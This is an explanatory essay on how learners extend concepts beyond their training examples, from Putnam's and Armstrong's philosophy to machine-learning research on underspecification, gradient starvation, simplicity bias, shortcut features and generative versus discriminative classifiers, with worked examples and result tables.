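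An article in the New Statesman (2025) gives one reason to think that people with different beliefs about cats can still mean the same animals by "cat". Two friends see a hairless cat run past, and only one of them knows that hairless cats exist. One says "There goes a cat" and the other says "That's not a cat." Most people would surely say that the friends disagree and that one of them is wrong. But if what each friend meant by "cat" depended on their beliefs about cats, they would mean different things, so they would not disagree and both would be right.

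Putnam's view still needs a standard for what counts as the same liquid. When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", the word covers whatever is the same liquid as most of what speakers have called "water". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, atomic number is enough to identify any chemical element, but philosophers dispute whether hidden structure settles matters in the same way for molecules. For example, a chemist may count heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary one, as a variety of water, even though an animal that drank nothing else would die. Putnam allowed some room for purposes. In a later reply, *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, he says that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" simply as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend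 on why he was translating. He still thought that a maker of dictionaries should record a difference in meaning.

Some concepts have no hidden structure to find. In *The Concept of Concept* (Morgan and Wolfendale), an interview, the philosopher Peter Wolfendale points out that a five-pound note is worth five pounds because people take it to be worth that much. One person can be wrong about this, but not everyone at once, whereas everyone could be wrong about black holes. When a new form of money appears, its users and their institutions settle whether it counts as money. A learner couldn't work out how to extend "money" to new cases by studying the chemistry of banknotes.

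### Do different learners find the same concepts?

A more recent answer combines Quine's interest in learners with Putnam's interest in the world. In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis, which has three parts. The first is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday life, and the third is that many kinds of learner would arrive at roughly the same summaries. If all three hold, "dog" is a natural extension in a strong sense, because the world makes it a useful concept for almost anybody.

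In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved that two learners' summaries can be worked out from each other if the learners make the same predictions about what they observe and each summary meets two conditions. The summary must be recoverable from each of two parts of the data, and it must contain everything the two parts have in common, so that once it is known, one part doesn't help to predict the other. A coin's bias approximately meets both conditions. If someone tosses the coin 2,000 times, the first thousand tosses and the second thousand each give a good estimate of the bias, and once the bias is known, the first thousand don't help to predict the second.

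This theorem gives conditions under which concepts can be translated, but the hypothesis itself remains a conjecture, because the proof does not establish that "dog", let alone "happiness", meets those conditions. It also assumes that the learners already agree about their observations. In the village of small black dogs, two learners could agree perfectly, and both would include "black" in their summary of what dogs are like. Neither could use the theorem to decide which parts of the summary to keep when the poodles arrive.

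There is some experimental support for the third part. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that, as vision and language models grow larger, they increasingly agree about how similar different pieces of data are. That looks like a shared standard of similarity of the sort Quine had in mind. The support is limited because people took the photographs and wrote the texts on which these models were trained, so the models could have picked up human ways of dividing things rather than arriving at them because of how the world is structured.

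### Several heirs to one concept

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes has several. Inertial mass needed a Newtonian universe to make sense, and when physicists moved to relativity they had no real choice about what should replace it. The everyday idea of temperature, as in "it feels hot today", has two successors, the physicist's quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the study of how warm or cold things feel to people. The two conflict on a winter morning, when a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature.

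He added that physics may mislead, since its extensions tend to look unique, possibly because physicists discarded the alternatives along the way. His favourite example from morality has the same weakness. He sees a relatively straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although giving women the vote seems to contradict what the men behind that phrase wrote and intended. The connection is easier to see for people living after women won the vote.

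"The right extension" can mean the one that the hidden nature of the samples determines, as with water, the one that a community decides on, as with money, or the one that serves a given purpose, as with the thylacine. These standards often agree. Where they don't, it is a mistake to blame a classifier for missing the natural extension until someone has decided which extension they wanted. "Small and black" is still the wrong rule for "dog", because no standard that anyone has proposed includes the rocks and excludes the poodles, and a rule is wrong if every serious standard disagrees with it.

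### Would these doubts rule out learning altogether?

Commenters on a forum post, *Implications of automated ontology identification*, argued about whether a machine can learn anything from examples if examples alone never determine how a concept extends to new cases. The post concerns a system meant to answer questions about hard cases, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, after people have labelled only the easy ones. It requires that the system never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and that it get at least one case right beyond those that people labelled.

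Together, these modest guarantees imply that people could add the newly answered case to the examples, train the system again, get another correct answer, and continue until it could answer practically everything. The post takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the guarantees.

One commenter thought the same conclusion could be reached more simply, because extrapolation cannot create information. Two settings can have the same labelled examples but different correct answers to a new question. For instance, the labels may fit both "dog" and "small black thing", though only "dog" includes a white poodle. A learner that must never wrongly answer "yes" therefore has to answer "no" to the poodle in both settings.

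The reply was that, by this argument, statistical learning would also be impossible. In practice, someone who hands over labelled pictures of cats and dogs doesn't have some other question in mind, although they always could. People also grasp one another's concepts from very few examples, and can often tell that the other person has understood.

Both sides have a point, but they disagree about what a learner must guarantee. The commenter's two settings show that no learner can be certain never to err, whatever the truth is. The standard guarantee in statistical learning is only that a rule which fits enough random examples will probably be right about most further examples *from the same source*. The pictures of cats and dogs work because the next pictures resemble the earlier ones. Doubts like Goodman's don't undermine that guarantee, but it doesn't cover the poodles, which come from a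 different source.

Other commenters suggested relaxing the demands. A system could answer "ambiguous" for a diamond taken apart and reassembled molecule by molecule, since there may be no correct answer. That suits concepts that can reasonably be extended in more than one way. The system could also say "yes" when it is 99% sure, but this works poorly with the plan of feeding answers back in. If errors were independent, the chance that a hundred successive additions were all correct would be about 37%.

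### When the order matters

Feeding answers back in causes trouble even when no single step looks like an error. Armstrong noticed that the final category can depend on the order in which somebody meets new things. In his example, a person knows only small black dogs and then enters an environment that also contains wolves and Saint Bernards. They might plausibly count the wolves as dogs, get used to this category, and end up with "dog-wolves" once they reach a world with every kind of dog and animal. Or they might reject the Saint Bernards at the first stage and finish with "small dogs". If they had gone straight to the wider world with their first examples, they would have ended up with "dogs".

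One reader found the general claim plausible but the example not very convincing. The criticism is fair, because people who first took wolves for dogs could easily change their minds after seeing more of both. Many zoologists also class the dog as a subspecies of the grey wolf, so "dog-wolves" is not obviously the worse category.

Suppose a concept starts with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the learner admits any number within 3 of the average of the current members. The average is 1, so 5 is too far away, at a distance of 4. But if the learner meets 3 and 4 first, it admits both, and the average rises to 2. Now 5 is at a distance of exactly 3, so the learner admits it too.

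The table follows a learner that meets the same three objects in two different orders and never reopens a decision.

| Order | Object | Members at that point | Average | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | in |
| | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | in |
| | 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3 | in |
| 5, 3, 4 | 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 4 | out |
| | 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | in |
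| | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | in |

The learner applies the same standard correctly every time, yet 5 belongs to the concept in the first case and not in the second. In Armstrong's notation, extending S to a middle environment and then extending the result to E′ can give a different category from extending S to E′ directly. If the learner had admitted only 3 or only 4 before meeting 5, the average would not have moved far enough to include 5.

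Two changes would remove the dependence on order in this example. The learner could reconsider every rejected object whenever the average moves, and then it would accept 5 whatever the order. Or it could measure every distance from the original examples' average, which stays at 1, and then it would always reject 5. The examples 0, 1 and 2 give no reason to prefer either result. Measuring from the original examples prevents drift, but it also stops the learner from using what it finds out later, whereas doctors used later findings when they stopped defining death by the heart.

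## How training picks one separating rule among many

Even if trainers have decided what should count as a dog, so that a white poodle does and a small black rock does not, their labelled examples still come from an environment where several rules make no mistakes. A neural network trained on those examples will learn one of these rules, or some mixture of them, and researchers now know a fair amount about which it will learn.

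A neural network computes a score from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start random. A formula called the loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly changing every weight slightly. In this procedure, only the labels carry information about what the trainers want.

### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that do equally well on new data from the training source. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. Their accuracy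 on new ImageNet photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ordinary test scores did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the pixelated photos. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

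The paper's simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days, so early on the number of cases grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts determine only that difference. β = 0.5 with D = 4 gives a rate of 0.25, and so does β = 0.35 with D = 10. The two versions fit the early weeks equally well, but at the peak the first has about 15% of the population infected at once and the second about 36%. A program that fits the model to early data will return one version or the other depending on where it starts its search.

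D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the training data reward the shortcut. One skin cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink may have reflected things the doctor knew about the patient that the photo didn't show, so a classifier that ignored it would have scored worse in training. When the correlation is complete, as with the wolves on snow, neither rule scores better in training.

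Chance can affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. The same researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that scored how similar two sentences were. Every version's scores correlated about equally well with human ratings, between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version scored a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these scores and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds.

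### How a strong feature weakens the signal for others

Several properties of training favour certain features whatever the random seed, and one of them follows from the usual loss function. If the seed alone determined which features a classifier relies on, classifiers would rely on shortcuts and intended features about equally often.

For a two-way choice, most trainers use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m), where m is the example's margin, the score in favour of the correct answer. The margin is negative when the classifier is wrong and grows as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct answer. Each example changes the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. This factor depends on the total margin, whichever feature produced it.

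Suppose the intended feature is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the shortcut feature is +3 and −3. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its feature's value, so the shortcut's weight grows three times as fast. When the margin reaches 5, the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, since 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5. Without the shortcut, the intended feature's weight would have to reach 5 to produce the same margin. Instead, its growth slows sharply at 0.5, because each step now changes the weights about 75 times less than the first step did.

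*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki and colleagues, studies this effect. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens with two features of unequal strength that interact during training. The proof applies to very wide networks, which behave almost like the weighted sum above.

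The researchers also tested ordinary networks. In one experiment, they arranged two classes of points so that a network had to use both horizontal and vertical position to separate them. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only horizontal position, although vertical position was still informative. Neither longer training nor several standard techniques for improving generalisation changed this.

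A second experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images. When the researchers reversed the relation between colour and label, accuracy fell to 23.7%. They then trained another network with a penalty on large scores, which keeps margins small so that the examples continue to change the network's weights. This raised accuracy to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The second network had learned the shapes as well as the colours.

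This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the penalty acts on the margins and does not single out colour or shape. It is less useful as an example of complete correlation, because the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Shape could therefore predict at most 75% of the labels, and colour was the better guide in training. The researchers also used the reversed images to tune the penalty, which trainers normally can't do.

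Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book can learn to follow the arrows without learning chess. The researchers accept that it learns the arrows but object that it stops there, because the same pages also show how to play.

### The widest margin

With the logistic loss, an example's effect on the weights becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so the weights keep changing even after the classifier gets every training example right. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. If some linear rule can sort the examples perfectly, gradient descent gradually turns the classifier towards the maximum-margin rule, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example.

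The examples nearest the boundary have the smallest margins, so they contribute the largest gradients. An example with a margin of 5 contributes about twenty times as much as one with a margin of 8. Late in training, the nearest examples supply almost all of the gradient and so determine which separating rule training picks.

In the example with two features, suppose every member of the first class is at (+1, +3) and every member of the second is at (−1, −3), where the first coordinate is the intended feature and the second is the shortcut. A conflicting case at (+1, −3) belongs to the first class by the intended feature and to the second by the shortcut. The table compares three rules that all sort the training examples perfectly. A positive score puts an item in the first class.

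| Rule | Weights | Distance from boundary to nearest example | Score for (+1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature only | (1, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| Shortcut feature only | (0, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| Maximum margin | (1, 3) | 3.16 | −8 |

The maximum-margin rule uses both features, not just the shortcut. It gets the conflicting case wrong because the intended feature contributes +1 to the score and the shortcut contributes −9. If the shortcut is weak, as in (+1, −0.2), the score is +0.4 and the intended feature outweighs the shortcut. A classifier like this can therefore seem to have the concept on some unfamiliar items and fail on others.

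If the two features had been equally strong, the conflicting case (+1, −1) would have scored zero. Daniels and colleagues describe something similar in networks that don't rely much more on one feature than the other. In these networks, the boundary with the widest margin cuts through the groups of conflicting cases, so the classifier's output doesn't consistently match either concept.

The maximum-margin rule gives the shortcut more weight in the table because the shortcut's values are larger, and their size depends on how the input represents it. If the intended feature had values of ±10, the rule would classify the conflicting case correctly. In a photograph, snow can change thousands of pixels while the shape of a muzzle changes only a few, but the number of pixels a feature changes is unrelated to what people mean by "wolf".

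The classifier that Soudry and colleagues studied approaches the maximum-margin rule very slowly, with the gap usually shrinking in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Their proof covers only linear classifiers and a few restricted kinds of network. They also report that Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, settled on a different rule.

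### The simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found networks that used only one feature, although a maximum-margin network would be expected to use every feature that helps. In their data, every feature predicted the label perfectly, but some required a more complicated rule. The simple feature needed a single cut-off, with one class above it and the other below. Along a complex feature, the classes alternated in five strips, so a rule needed four cut-offs.

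Each item had one simple feature and 49 complex ones. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the items so that it no longer predicted the label. They then scored the network on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the simple feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the complex features at once. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data when the researchers removed the simple one. A network still relied on the simple feature even when there were 249 complex ones.

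The same happened with images. Images in one class showed a handwritten 0 above a photo of a car, and those in the other showed a handwritten 1 above a photo of a truck. Four widely used network designs relied entirely on the digits, and shuffling the vehicles had no effect. However, one of these designs could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

In another data set, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while every complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used the simple feature, and got about 95% of new items right. They scored 98% or more on the training data, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a better rule.

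Gradient starvation may explain why training favours simple features. A feature with a single cut-off helps from the first few steps, whereas a feature with four cut-offs helps only after several parts of the network have changed together. By then the simple feature may already have produced large margins, which leave little gradient for learning the complex one. Shah and colleagues proved that small networks prefer a simple feature even when a complex one separates the classes by a wider gap, so the preference for simple features can override the preference for wide margins.

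Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that the evidence for simplicity bias came from partly artificial data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. They defined it and proved the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives another proof for a different toy problem, but nobody has counted the cut-offs needed to recognise a dog in a photo.

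The bias also varies with how a network is built and trained. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam was less prone to it than plain gradient descent and learned more varied features. However, Pezeshki and colleagues found that switching to Adam did not help in their experiment with the shifted points. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the bias depends heavily on a network's activation functions, the simple operations it applies between layers. Researchers settled on the usual ones by trial and error, largely on image tasks.

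A bias towards simple rules helps whenever the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the training data. On average the bias does more good than harm, which is probably why the usual designs have it. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examined CLIP, a family of models that learn from images paired with text. After further training on a specific task, models with a stronger bias did better on out-of-distribution images.

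### When more data helps

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compressing the labels. The compressed description contains the learner's rule, stated once, and the information needed to specify every label that the rule doesn't determine. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total only if it saves enough on the labels. Their theory predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training data grow, and networks did so in their partly artificial tests.

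For example, suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but never errs, while the shortcut errs on 5% of the examples. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.29 bits per example, so after roughly 3,500 examples the shortcut and its corrections take more bits than the intended rule. If the shortcut errs on only 1%, this happens after about 12,400 examples. If it never errs, the shortcut remains the shorter description however many examples the trainers collect.

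### Larger and pretrained models

Many engineers now start with a network already trained on a huge, varied collection and train it further on their own task, which is called fine-tuning. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues tested such a network, which had learned from a separate collection of images before they fine-tuned it on ImageNet. It got 55.5% of the pixelated photos right, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary networks. However, copies with different seeds still varied more on distorted images than on normal ones.

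*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) later found a similar pattern in larger models. It tested 15 large models that answer questions about images, and even the best frequently relied on shortcuts. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped the models handle shortcuts that were not in those examples, but lowered their overall performance.

*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) examined whether irrelevant properties, such as a document's format, affected the answers of language models that answer questions from documents. In the Qwen2.5 family, resistance to such properties generally rose with size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, then fell for most of the properties at 72 billion. A model trained to reason step by step did worse than the model it was built on.

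*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it examined three Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, that were fine-tuned on the same examples. One pattern in those examples taught the models to drop the usual opening "Sure, here is the code" when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". Another led them to answer more briefly in Malay and Indonesian. All three models clearly learned such patterns. The smallest followed them most consistently, but the models did not improve steadily with size.

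These measurements cover particular open models, so they can't establish how the largest systems of late 2026 behave. But the Tülu result fits the mechanism. Broad pretraining shows a model many conflicting cases, which should weaken common shortcuts, but it can't supply conflicting cases for a pattern that exists only in the fine-tuning examples. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same process in language models. The loss on an example drops as soon as the model picks up one easy feature, such as a familiar phrase, even if it has not learned the features that require reasoning.

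### Hair, chest drains, snow and tanks

Standard tests provide the best-measured cases with real photographs. CelebA contains 162,000 training pictures of celebrities, of which only 1,387 show blond men. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair. It classified 94.6% of all faces correctly, but only 40.4% of the blond men. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, report 88.8% accuracy overall on this test, but 32.2% for the worst combination of bird and background. Random guessing would get about half of these difficult cases right, so the networks must have been following the wrong feature rather than just being uncertain.

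The networks failed even though both data sets contain a few cases where the shortcut conflicts with the intended feature. Li and colleagues argue that once a network has used the shortcut to fit the majority of cases, little signal remains for learning the intended feature, and the network memorises the conflicting cases. This is much what Shah's experiments would suggest. Li and colleagues recommend models that learn what each class looks like. A network that scores poorly may still have partly learned the intended feature, since retraining only its last layer can sometimes make the network use it.

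Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, and his colleagues reported in 2020 that a pneumothorax detector, when scored separately on patients with and without a chest drain, did worse on those without one. The average score hid this because many of the patients with collapsed lungs in the test data already had drains.

In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked a small set of training photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and the classifier then labelled huskies in snow as wolves. They wanted to find out whether people would notice the problem when they saw which parts of a photo the classifier had used. Writers often cite theLIME husky case as a network that happened to learn snow, as Daniels and colleagues do in passing. The experiment shows that a classifier can rely on the background when it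 is completely correlated with the label, but it doesn't show how often such correlations occur by accident.

The story about the tanks is probably untrue. In their post *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman call it apocryphal and quote a version that Neil Fraser published in 1998. In that version, the Pentagon trained a network on photos of forests with and without hidden tanks. The network passed a test on photos the researchers had kept back, but gave random results on a new set, because all the original tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. The post's opening summary reverses the weather and puts the tanks in sunshine.

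Leask and colleagues then recreated the story in an experiment. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The model perfectly separated the training pictures they display, but confused tanks and forests in new pictures where brightness was a less reliable guide. They give no accuracy figures and were promoting their company's remedy, so the experiment shows only that a pretrained model can fail in this way when someone designs the data to cause the failure.

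## Classifiers that model each class instead of the boundary

The networks described so far were trained to predict labels, so they only had to learn what separates wolves from the other class. Engineers can instead train a model of what the members of each class look like, then assign a new item to the class it fits best. A model of dogs has to include fur and legs, even in a village where "small and black" is enough to pick out every dog.

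### Two directions of probability

Let x be the input, such as a picture, and let y be its label. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given the label. When y is "dog", this is how likely a dog is to look like the thing in the picture. Bayes' rule then turns the description into a label:

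p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the share of items that have label y. Since p(x) is the same for every label, the classifier can pick the label with the largest p(x|y) × p(y).

Naive Bayes is the simplest classifier of this kind. It treats features as independent within each class and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose it learns from the ten small black dogs, ten bushes and ten houses, and records whether each object is black, is furry and moves by itself. The dogs have all three properties and the other objects have none. To avoid probabilities of zero, the method adds to each class one imaginary example with each property and one without it. A dog then has an 11/12 chance of being black and a 1/12 chance of not being black. For non-dogs, the chances are 1/22 and 21/22.

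A white poodle is furry and moves but isn't black. This combination of features has a probability of 1/12 × 11/12 × 11/12 = 0.070 among dogs and 21/22 × 1/22 × 1/22 = 0.002 among non-dogs. After weighting by the shares of dogs and non-dogs, the classifier gives the poodle a 95% chance of being a dog and a small black rock a 7% chance.

Both answers are right because two of the three features on the list are good. If the list had been "black", "dark in photographs" and "furry", the method would have counted colour twice and rejected the poodle.

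Logistic regression, the discriminative counterpart of naive Bayes, can correct for such repetition because it adjusts all its weights together to predict the label. Ng and Jordan (2001) compared the two methods in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. Logistic regression has the lower error given enough data, but naive Bayes may approach its own, higher final error with far fewer examples, because the number it needs for good estimates grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Naive Bayes can therefore do better when examples are scarce.

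Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, looked for the same pattern in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Among 12-layer networks, the generative ones did better on small training sets, and their advantage shrank as the training sets grew. Single-layer networks did not show the pattern. However, these comparisons used new items from the training source, and a learner could do better on those without doing better on poodles.

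### How image and text generators classify

Naive Bayes assumes that pixels are independent within each class, so it is too crude to model photographs, where neighbouring pixels depend on one another. Researchers returned to generative classifiers once image generators were good enough to estimate p(x|y).

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Engineers add random noise to a picture and train the network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its label. The same network can classify a new picture in four steps.

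1. The system adds random noise to the picture.
2. It runs the network once with the label "dog" and once with the label "cat", and measures how far each prediction is from the noise that it added.
3. It repeats this with many samples of noise, some strong and some weak, and averages the errors for each label.
4. It outputs the label with the smallest average error.

The average error stands in for the probability of the picture, which a diffusion model cannot calculate directly.

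An autoregressive model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To use one as a classifier, engineers train it on texts that each start with a marker for the correct class. Given a new comment, the system puts the "toxic" marker in front and adds up the log probabilities of the comment's tokens, each conditioned on the marker and the earlier tokens. It does the same with the "not toxic" marker and picks the label with the higher total. This takes one run of the network per label. If engineers put the marker at the end instead, the network predicts the label from the text, as a discriminative classifier does.

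Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned existing image generators into classifiers and compared them with people. One generator, Imagen, had a shape bias of 99%, which means that when an object's shape suggested one category and its texture another, it almost always went by the shape. People also rely mainly on shape. But Li and colleagues point out that this result could be due to Imagen's training data, an enormous collection of captioned images, rather than the generative method.

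### Steady features and strong features

Linear discriminant analysis, a method that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936, is simple enough to work through by hand. It describes each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points around a centre, μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. A matrix Σ records how much the features vary within a class, and the method uses the same Σ for both classes. When it compares the logarithms of p(x|+) and p(x|−), the squared terms cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of the features with weights

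w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

If the features vary independently within each class, each weight is the distance between the two centres divided by that feature's variance.

In the earlier example, the two classes were centred on (+1, +3) and (−1, −3), where the first number is the intended feature and the second is the shortcut, and every item was exactly at its class centre. Suppose instead that items vary around the centres, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the intended feature and 1 for the shortcut. The variances are 0.0225 and 1, so the weights are 2/0.0225 = 88.9 and 6/1 = 6. The conflicting case (+1, −3) scores 88.9 − 18, or about +71, so the classifier correctly puts it in the first class.

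This item fits neither class well. Its intended feature is typical of the first class, but its shortcut feature is 6 standard deviations from that class's centre. Its shortcut feature is typical of the second class, but its intended feature is more than 13 standard deviations from that class's centre, which is a much less likely mismatch.

| Variance of intended feature | Variance of shortcut | Weights | Score for (+1, −3) | Result |
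|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0225 | 1 | (88.9, 6) | +71 | right |
| 0.36 | 1 | (5.6, 6) | −12 | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 6) | −16 | wrong |

With equal variances, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 3, the same as under the maximum-margin rule in the earlier example. The intended feature outweighs the shortcut only if its class centres are further apart *in standard deviations*. In the first row, its centres are 13.3 standard deviations apart, compared with 6 for the shortcut.

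This helps even when the labels don't favour the intended feature over the shortcut. With a standard deviation of 1, the shortcut points to the wrong class about once in 740 items, so a hundred training items would probably contain no conflicting case. The classifier would still give more weight to the intended feature, because it estimates how much each feature varies within a class, which can't be learned from the labels alone.

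However, the intended feature can vary more than an unintended one. Wolves stand, lie down and turn their heads, while snow is much the same white in every picture. If whiteness varies less than the animal's appearance, relative to the gap between the classes, this method will classify by the snow.

### Five tests with realistic shifts

Li and colleagues compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five standard tests, including the blond men in CelebA and the birds in Waterbirds. Camelyon trains classifiers on tissue slides from three hospitals and tests them on slides from a fourth. FMoW uses satellite images, and its test images come from a different period than the training images. CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic, and many mention a group such as Muslims or women.

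The researchers trained the classifiers from scratch so that none could benefit from a larger collection of labelled pictures. They chose settings using only held-out items from the training source, whereas many studies of shortcuts tune their methods on the groups where the shortcut fails. They used diffusion models with default settings for images and an autoregressive model for text.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shifted" means the fourth hospital for Camelyon and the worst-scoring group for the other tests.

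| Test | Standard, ordinary items | Generative, ordinary items | Standard, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on the shifted items in all five tests. On CivilComments they gained eight points in the worst group but lost nearly eleven points overall, which a website's moderators might not accept. On CelebA, training a standard classifier on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people was much simpler and worked almost as well, reaching 68.9% on the worst group. The same balancing did not help on Waterbirds.

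A classifier can also do well on shifted items because it is more accurate overall. To check for this, the researchers plotted accuracy on shifted items against ordinary accuracy for many classifiers. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lay on the same line as the discriminative ones. Their large gain on Waterbirds is therefore about what a discriminative classifier with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to achieve, if one could be trained. On CelebA, CivilComments and possibly Camelyon, the generative classifiers lay above the line, which is better evidence that modelling each class changes how a classifier generalises.

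### Looking for the cause

The proposed explanation is that generative classifiers are much less prone to gradient starvation, the loss of training signal once a network is confident. A model that has to predict every word of a comment still has a lot to learn after it has picked up the shortcut.

Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments by measuring how strongly each example influenced the network's weights during training. In the discriminative network, the influence of the majority examples soon fell to almost nothing. The influence of the minority examples, here toxic comments about Black people, started high and then faded too. In the generative network, both groups kept about equal influence, which grew slightly. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show what the generative network kept learning. Some of it could concern punctuation or common phrases unrelated to toxicity,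 since a model can always make a given text a little more probable.

They also ruled out several other explanations. One was that learning to generate text gives a network better features, which would help any classifier. To test this, they moved the class marker from the front of each comment to the end, so that the network learned to predict both the text and the label. This network got 35.4% of the worst group right, compared with 35.7% for a network that learned only the label and 61.4% for the one with the marker in front. All three networks were the same size, so size could not explain the difference either. On images, the diffusion model was about fifteen times larger than the smallest standard network, but larger standard networks did no better on Waterbirds.

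The case against a third explanation, that the diffusion models benefited from a pretrained encoder, is weaker. The models worked on compressed images from an encoder that another group had trained on other data, an exception to the rule of training from scratch. Replacing this encoder with a simple statistical one raised accuracy at Camelyon's fourth hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%, but lowered accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%. The researchers concluded that the encoder had no consistent effect across tests. That seems fair, although more than a third of the improvement on Waterbirds disappeared with the encoder.

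### Where the advantage reverses

The same researchers used artificial data to study when a generative classifier should do better. Each item had an intended feature centred on +1 or −1, a shortcut equal to B or −B, and about a thousand irrelevant features. The shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the intended feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, linear discriminant analysis gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples. Logistic regression needed thousands of examples to stop relying on the shortcut.

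When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the result reversed, and linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and conflicting items. It also did worse when the irrelevant features varied little, because logistic regression was then less likely to rely on chance patterns in them.

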